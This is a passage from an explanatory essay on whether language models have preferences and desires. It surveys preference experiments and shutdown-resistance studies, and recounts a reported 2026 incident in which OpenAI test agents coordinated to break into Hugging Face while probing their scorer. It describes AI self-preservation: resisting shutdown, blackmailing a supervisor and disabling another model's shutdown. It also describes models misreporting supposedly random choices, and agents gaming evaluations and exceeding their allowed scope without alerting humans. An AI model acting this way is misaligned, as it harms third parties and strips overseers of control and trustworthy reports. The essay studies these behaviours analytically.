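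*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that the inconsistencies in models' choices are partly systematic. In one example, a model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking can produce these choices, and similar patterns remained after controls for the order and labels of the options. The model may still have preferences, since people also sometimes make circular choices when they weigh age in one comparison and occupation in another.

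Other preferences seem to depend on the wording. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes tests of whether Qwen3 models choose a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. The models very strongly favored the larger, later reward, but their choices were unstable.

Developers have run similar tests. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 consistently avoided harmful tasks and tended to end harmful simulated conversations when it could. This is a fairly clear behavioural preference. But Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so the result is better evidence of whether the training worked than of whether the model wants anything.

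### Giving up points to avoid pain

Animals sometimes put up with more extreme temperatures for tastier food, and biologists treat such trade-offs as some evidence that animals feel pleasure and discomfort. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea for nine language models. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, and its stated goal was to maximise points. In the first game, the model was told that choosing 3 would also cause it a moment of pain, and in the second, that choosing 2 would give it a moment of pleasure. The experimenters varied the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure and ran each version 50 times.

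When no pain or pleasure was stated, all nine models chose 3 every time. When pain was stated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the points if it was mild and gave up a point if it was severe. GPT-4o Mini made a similar trade-off for pleasure, so four of the nine models made a trade-off. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was, perhaps because their developers had trained or configured them to be cautious.

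However, the models received only written descriptions of pain. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain on one scale but went back to collecting points when the pain was "excruciating", probably because it wrongly ranked "excruciating" as the weaker term. A rat given electric shocks could not make this mistake, because a stronger shock hurts more regardless of what it is called.

Keeling and colleagues suggest that a model might represent how strongly pain motivates people, and use this to produce a human-like answer, without itself being motivated by pain. Similarly, a novelist can work out what a frightened character would do without being frightened. The researchers don't treat the experiment as a test of whether the models feel anything.

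### Whether preferences affect how models work

Adams and Dickinson tested whether rats had goals by changing the value of a food and checking whether the rats still worked for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a comparable test on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

They first fitted preferences to each model's choices, much as Mazeika's team had done. The fitted values predicted other choices of the same kind with an average accuracy of 94%. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts. The researchers presented each task as a competition and told the model that if its entry won, the sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. The model ranked that outcome high for half of the entries and low for the other half.

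Three other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each. Leaving out ties, the judges preferred the entry with the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Entries written in response to a plea to try hard beat entries written without one 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

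When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no cause attached. The models were therefore not simply doing equally good work for every sponsor, as a conscientious translator might. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so the result may reflect a learned aversion to helping with harm. The ordinary rankings had no comparable effect.

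*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that preferences fitted to models' answers to direct questions did not accurately predict the models' choices in the final rounds of games. The most consistent error concerned how much money the model itself ended up with.

Preferences seem to affect what models tell people. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked recent models to score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a new conversation, a user asked the model to settle an argument between friends by picking one of two activities completely at random. GPT models, Gemini and some versions of Claude were more likely to pick activities they had scored highly, and usually presented the choice as random.

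In another test, a user wanted an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, but mentioned that an estimate below 40 million would trigger a donation to a good cause and a higher one would help a bad cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million. It then revised its assumptions several times, insisting that it was being honest, and ended with 36 million.

In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This conflicts somewhat with the results from the writing competitions. A preference may matter more when the task itself helps the recipient than when a sponsor promises an unrelated benefit, but an exploratory result can't settle this.

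### Imitation

A model might report that it enjoys creative work and finds counting tedious because that is how people talk. Nahum's team found some support for this when they asked 162 people how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of a person and at 0.39 with what they expected of an AI. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they could not do but people often say they would enjoy.

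One could distinguish a model's own preferences from imitation by looking for preferences that differ from those in human writing and still predict the model's behaviour. Betley's team came close to such a test when they asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Imitation of ordinary human writing doesn't easily explain these differences, because the models presumably learned from much of the same text. But Claude's later training may have taught it to play the role of a product loyal to Anthropic, which would still be imitation.

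A more direct test would be to train a model on text with all discussion of motivation removed, and see whether it still chose some tasks over others. This would be expensive, and removing everything relevant would be hard. A model that began by imitating people could still have preferences now. Children get many of their tastes by copying other people, and those tastes later guide what they do when there is nobody to copy.

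### Compliance

The models' apparent motivation may also come from the experimenter's prompt. A model told that trying hard is futile may take this as advice not to bother. In the choice experiment, the models picked a task with this warning about 12% of the time and one with a promised reward of $1,000 about 81% of the time. A helpful assistant might make the same choices just by following hints about what the user wanted.

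If a preference is just compliance, it should disappear when the user asks for something else, and it often does. *Right vs. Right* (2024) describes dilemmas in which experimenters told each model to favour the value it had originally rejected. GPT-4o changed its choice 71% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83%.

The random picks are better evidence of something more than compliance, because the user had told the model to ignore any preferences. People are also bad at choosing at random, so a model might just drift towards familiar activities, which it might also score highly. But the bias remained when the experimenters gave the models a precise clock that they could have used to choose randomly. It was smallest when the models could flip a virtual coin. The low-scoring activities also tended to be riskier or more controversial, so a model might avoid them for the user's sake. That would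 still be a preference, but one about what is good for the user.

### Playing a character

Mazeika's team used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the policy preferences of American politicians, but this does not show that Llama wanted what each politician wanted. The preferences a model expresses as a helpful assistant might likewise belong only to a character it plays.

Experimenters could test whether a preference belongs to a model or to the character it is playing by giving the model many characters. Preferences that persist across them would be better candidates for the model's own than those that change with each character. Zhou and Ackerman ran a related experiment, telling models they were either "world-class" or "skilled" at a task. The world-class entries won 61% of the time. Roles can therefore affect how well a model works, but the experiment didn't examine whether they change what it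 prefers.

The comparison with acting may also be misleading. We know that an actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to be king partly because he stops behaving like Macbeth when the play ends. A language model has no obvious behavior outside its roles. If it plays the same assistant in nearly every conversation, and that assistant's preferences reliably affect what it does, it is less clear what we add by saying that the preferences belong only to a character.

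### A biased judge

GPT-4o graded the work in Nahum's experiments, including its own. Language models can be biased judges. When Betley's team had coding agents pick the best of several answers, the agents favoured those labelled as the work of more capable models, although the same model had written them all. GPT-4o didn't see the motivation ratings when it graded the work, so it could not have matched its grades to them. But it might still have graded more generously on the kinds of task that models rate as motivating.

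One way to check is to use a measure that needs no judge. Answers to tasks with higher ratings were longer, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.30, and longer answers are not necessarily better. For the programming and mathematics tasks, software could check whether the answers were correct. Zhou and Ackerman used a panel of judges, showed them each pair of entries in both orders, and had software measure features such as length and vocabulary. These features did not differ reliably between entries for favoured and unfavoured outcomes, so bias in the judges is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

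### Looking inside the models

Mazeika's team also trained probes, like the one that recovered the Othello board, to predict from a model's internal activity how much it valued an outcome. In larger models, the probes explained the model's choices almost as well as the fitted values did, so the internal activity contained information about value in a fairly simple form.

This doesn't show that the model uses the information when it chooses. One could test whether it does by altering the activity that represents an outcome's value, as in the Othello experiments. If the model's choices and plans both changed to match, that would be much better evidence that the state motivates it.

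Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a probe might seem to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true when it really detects whether experts widely believe it. Similarly, a probe for value might detect what most people would approve of rather than what the model values. The two would usually coincide, so researchers would have to find cases where they differ and see which one the model's behaviour follows. Friedman and Duede conclude that examining a model's internal states can't replace testing its behaviour in many different contexts.

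### How the theories of desire apply

If a desire is a disposition to act, these results partly support the claim that language models have desires. The activity scores predicted choices in a different conversation, even against instructions, so they seem to reflect at least preferences in Spurrett's sense. The giraffe estimates suggest something closer to a desire, because Claude's revisions served the donation, an outcome the user had not asked it to bring about. But a desire should guide many different actions, and the rankings from paired choices made no difference to how well models wrote. The claim that models have some desires is therefore more plausible than the claim that every stable ranking is a desire.

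These experiments give almost no support to the pleasure theory, because a model can say that it enjoys a task, or give up a point to avoid pain, whether or not it feels anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an intermediate position from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who counts a being as a borderline believer if it has the behaviour that goes with a belief but not the conscious experience. If we treated desire the same way, a language model whose preferences consistently guided its actions would be a borderline case even if it felt nothing.

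These experiments can't test Schroeder's theory, which requires reward-based learning. The models never received the promised $1,000, and nothing they did changed their parameters. A test would have to follow a model during training or look for reward-based learning within a conversation.

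## What AI agents that exceed their instructions show about motive

The models in those experiments mostly answered questions or wrote short texts. AI agents can work on a task for hours or days, and in 2026 some of them did things their developers had tried to prevent. People had argued for years about whether machines would behave like this, and why.

### Whether a machine would try to survive

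In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply any itself. They say we associate it with dominance because cleverness helped our ancestors win fights over rank. But orangutans, also among the most intelligent animals, live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems, which never went through natural selection, had no need to evolve a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

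Steven Pinker had made a similar point in 2015, complaining that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Shermer, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, 2017). Boden reached the same conclusion from her claim that machines have no needs. The editor Abbas Raza went further in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), writing that only a fully Darwinian process could give a creature purposes as independent as ours.

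Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that surviving and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call these instrumental goals because the machine pursues them only as a means to something else. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Nautilus that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to do what we asked.

Zador and LeCun deny that machines would value survival as an end, and Omohundro says they would value it as a means, so both sides could be right about motives. A driver, for example, has no urge to own petrol but still fills the tank before a long journey. The two sides disagree about behaviour, because Zador and LeCun also conclude that robots will stay under our command.

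Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains a more exact version of Omohundro's argument, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, in which case someone will press it with probability g. Or it can interfere and reduce that probability to f. If U is how well the agent's goals will be met if it keeps running, and P is how well they will be met if it is shut down, then in terms of expected value it gains this much by interfering:

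(g − f) × (U − P)

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each maths problem it solves. It has solved three out of ten and will solve the rest if left running, so its total reward is 10 if it keeps running (U) and 3 if it is shut down (P). If interfering cuts the chance of shutdown from 0.8 to 0.1, the agent's expected gain is 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. The calculation includes no wish to exist. If the agent would get more reward by being shut down, the gain from interfering would be negative, and it would do better to press the shutdown button itself.

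The calculation assumes that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button. If it counted interference as a loss of 5, it would leave the button alone. Thorstad thinks this is a serious gap in the argument, because an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and survival may help with one goal and conflict with another. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks.

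The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a similar objection in Nautilus, saying that a person you send for a cup of coffee doesn't start collecting resources and making sure nobody can stop them. She is right about people, but people care about many things besides coffee. A machine trained mainly to finish tasks might have less to hold it back.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has a different reason for concern. He argues that competition among AI systems will itself select for selfish traits, since the systems that become common will be the ones that are good at getting themselves copied and kept running. Boudry and Friederich's reply, that developers choose which systems to copy much as breeders choose dogs, depends on developers staying in control. Quillette reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI systems that can evolve to be risky long before they reach human-level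 intelligence. (Viruses manage to spread without any intelligence.)

These views predict different things about when a machine will resist being shut down:

| View | When a machine should resist shutdown |
|---|---|
| Machines did not evolve, so they have no urge to survive | Never for its own sake |
| Survival is useful for almost any goal | When shutdown would interfere with its goals, unless obeying matters more to it |
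| Competition selects for selfish systems | More and more often over successive generations, if resisting helps systems to spread |

### Models that prevented their own shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model was working through a list of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of trials.

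When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the user added that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that in one comparison, however, stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%.

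Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models might simply be unsure which instruction came first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested this with a similar set of maths problems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a strict standard, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. Each figure comes from 1,000 trials:

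| What the researchers told the model | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before everything else, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but you will also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

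A machine with a strong urge to survive should have resisted most when it faced being wiped, but the model complied every time. It also did not object to being shut down after finishing its work. Both results fit the idea that it had been trying to complete the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the model could still have a mild preference for survival, because a test so sensitive to wording would not reliably detect one.

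It may be too generous to the model to call the original instructions unclear. One reader pointed out that if a teacher told you to do a maths quiz but to let anyone who asked take your pen, you wouldn't hide the pen. The researchers answer that the model often treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle. It raised this possibility in 33% of the trials in which it failed to comply, and in 89% of such trials when it had been warned. They compare it to a player in an escape room who hears that picking up the key will end the game.

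Another reader objected, rightly it seems, that a clear instruction stops the behaviour without removing the reason for it. In the button example, an agent that counts interference as a loss of 5 behaves perfectly, but without that loss it would still gain 4.9 from staying on. The experiment shows that the models gave more weight to a clear instruction than to finishing the maths, but not what they would do if more depended on finishing.

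Some other tests are weaker evidence than they first appear. In London in 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced, and said the chatbot really did not want to be shut down. Nautilus found in the transcripts of such a test that the researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered.

Anthropic's blackmail test is harder to explain in this way. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic also tried a version in which the models had no stated goal and their replacement would have the same aims. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others cited distrust of the supervisor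 or the harm their removal would do to the company. Anthropic could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire to survive, and suspected a mixture of causes.

This is probably the best experimental evidence for a survival drive, because the models had no task to finish. But the emails read like the setup for a thriller, and a model that has learned from human fiction could be continuing the story. The threat would then imitate a desire to survive, though it could still harm the supervisor.

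In April, Fortune (2026) reported on tests in which models protected *other* models. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had interacted well with, even though the prompts didn't stress finishing a task. A survival drive doesn't explain this, and it isn't obvious what goal protecting the other model would serve. Loyalty learned from human writing might explain it. The result also suggests that we shouldn't assume all resistance to shutdown has the same cause.

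### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an agent can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test and meant each agent to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face.

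Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions required each agent to use a particular weakness in its target. This was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the targets.

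The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without using the weakness. But most believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. They went to Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100.

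These numbers are rough because an AI model classified the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators had little time to check its work. That model was also one of those that had taken part in the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own investigators came to a slightly different view, that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. The two motives would have led to many of the same actions, so they are difficult to tell apart without the agents' reasoning, which may not accurately record what caused the actions.

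The agents also wrongly believed that OpenAI was using a scorer that read their records. In fact, they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The break-in makes sense only if we credit the agents with both an aim, to pass, and a false belief about what passing required. We can explain why a rat runs to an empty water spout in the same way, by saying that it wants water and believes the spout has some. The agents' aim also led them to ask each other for help, divide up the work and build shared tools. None of this is evidence that they felt anything, but if a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to guide many different actions, they come much closer to having one than the models whose stated preferences made no difference to their essays.

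Unclear instructions don't explain the break-in well, because the agents often wrote that what they were doing was not allowed. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents held back, though none of them alerted a human. One decided not to take part in the attack, and another blocked a plan to email a researcher through a hacked system, judging that this would be contacting him under false pretences.

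### What the agents gave up

If the agents had a survival drive, it was weak. Some ran experiments that were likely to end their own run or make them fail, because the results would help the others. One that could have kept going for a long time agreed to stop early, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run such an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently gave in when a third agent insisted.

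These sacrifices were often small. Many of the volunteers had nearly used up their computing budget or believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. When agents hesitated, they mostly wrote about losing the chance to pass or wasting the rest of their budget, rather than about coming to an end. This is roughly what we would expect from Omohundro's argument, since a run is worth preserving only while it can still achieve something.

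However, a desire to pass doesn't explain why agents helped each other. Some arranged for information to reach the others after they had submitted their own work, when it could no longer benefit them. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might be the reason, but the investigators did not look into it.

This generosity could be consistent with Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness, because about 95% of the agents were running on the same model. If selection acts on models, it could favour one whose copies make sacrifices for each other, just as Hamilton's rule allows for sacrifices between close relatives. Agents could then be generous to copies of the same model while the model as a whole was selfish towards everyone else.

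That is only a possibility, because the incident did not involve selection among models and the agents left no descendants. They did pass on habits. For example, one agent set up an inbox to avoid the clutter on the message board, and others copied the idea. Useful habits that spread by copying are part of cultural evolution, but a few days of copying can't show whether competition makes AI systems selfish. To find out, researchers would have to compare many generations of models and check whether the more self-protective ones were copied more.

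The July break-in may not have been isolated. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but made only 27 of these incidents public. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. In one alleged incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent got out of its isolated environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

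### What "disobedient" can mean

People who call these agents disobedient may have any of three things in mind:

- An agent can pursue the task it was given too far, like a taxi driver who runs red lights because the passenger is late.
- It can pursue what its training rewarded instead of what it was asked to do, like a pupil who has learned that good marks bring praise and so copies the answers.
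- It can pursue an end of its own, one that nobody asked for and that it brings to many different tasks, like an accountant who diverts money from every client.

Most of the shutdown results with maths problems look like cases of models pursuing a task too far. The models usually stopped resisting shutdown when they had finished the problems or when someone made it clear that shutdown took priority.

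The Hugging Face incident is less clear, and OpenAI has described it in two ways. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying in July that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", which suggests they were too eager to complete the task. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The August description seems more accurate, because the agents gave up on exploiting the particular weakness they had been assigned but still tried to look as if they had done it. We would expect this if training had rewarded them for passing tests, honestly or not.

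Nobody has publicly shown which training produced the behaviour. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI found that it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how it arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to answer this, among other questions, and to establish whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning encouraged the behaviour.

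The evidence that any of these systems had a goal of its own is weak. The blackmail without a stated goal, the protection of other models and the help that agents gave each other all suggest one, but imitation or training to cooperate could explain them. The evidence would be stronger if a model pursued the same unrequested goal across many unrelated tasks, including some that nobody was going to score. That goal might still have come from training, but this alone wouldn't rule out its being the machine's own.

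The agents did the same damage whether they were being overzealous, chasing high scores or acting for themselves, and Hugging Face had to shut them out of its systems. In the discussion under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one reader argued that a machine that works out afresh in every session that avoiding shutdown would help with its current task is about as dangerous as one with a lasting wish to survive.

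One of the post's defenders disagreed, because a goal that comes from the prompt is easier to control. People can write limits into the same prompt and tell the model to put them first. This is a good reason to find out what motivates an agent, since clearer instructions may fix a misunderstanding but won't remove an aim instilled by training. The July agents already had instructions that ruled out what they did, so the more likely remedy is to change what training rewards.
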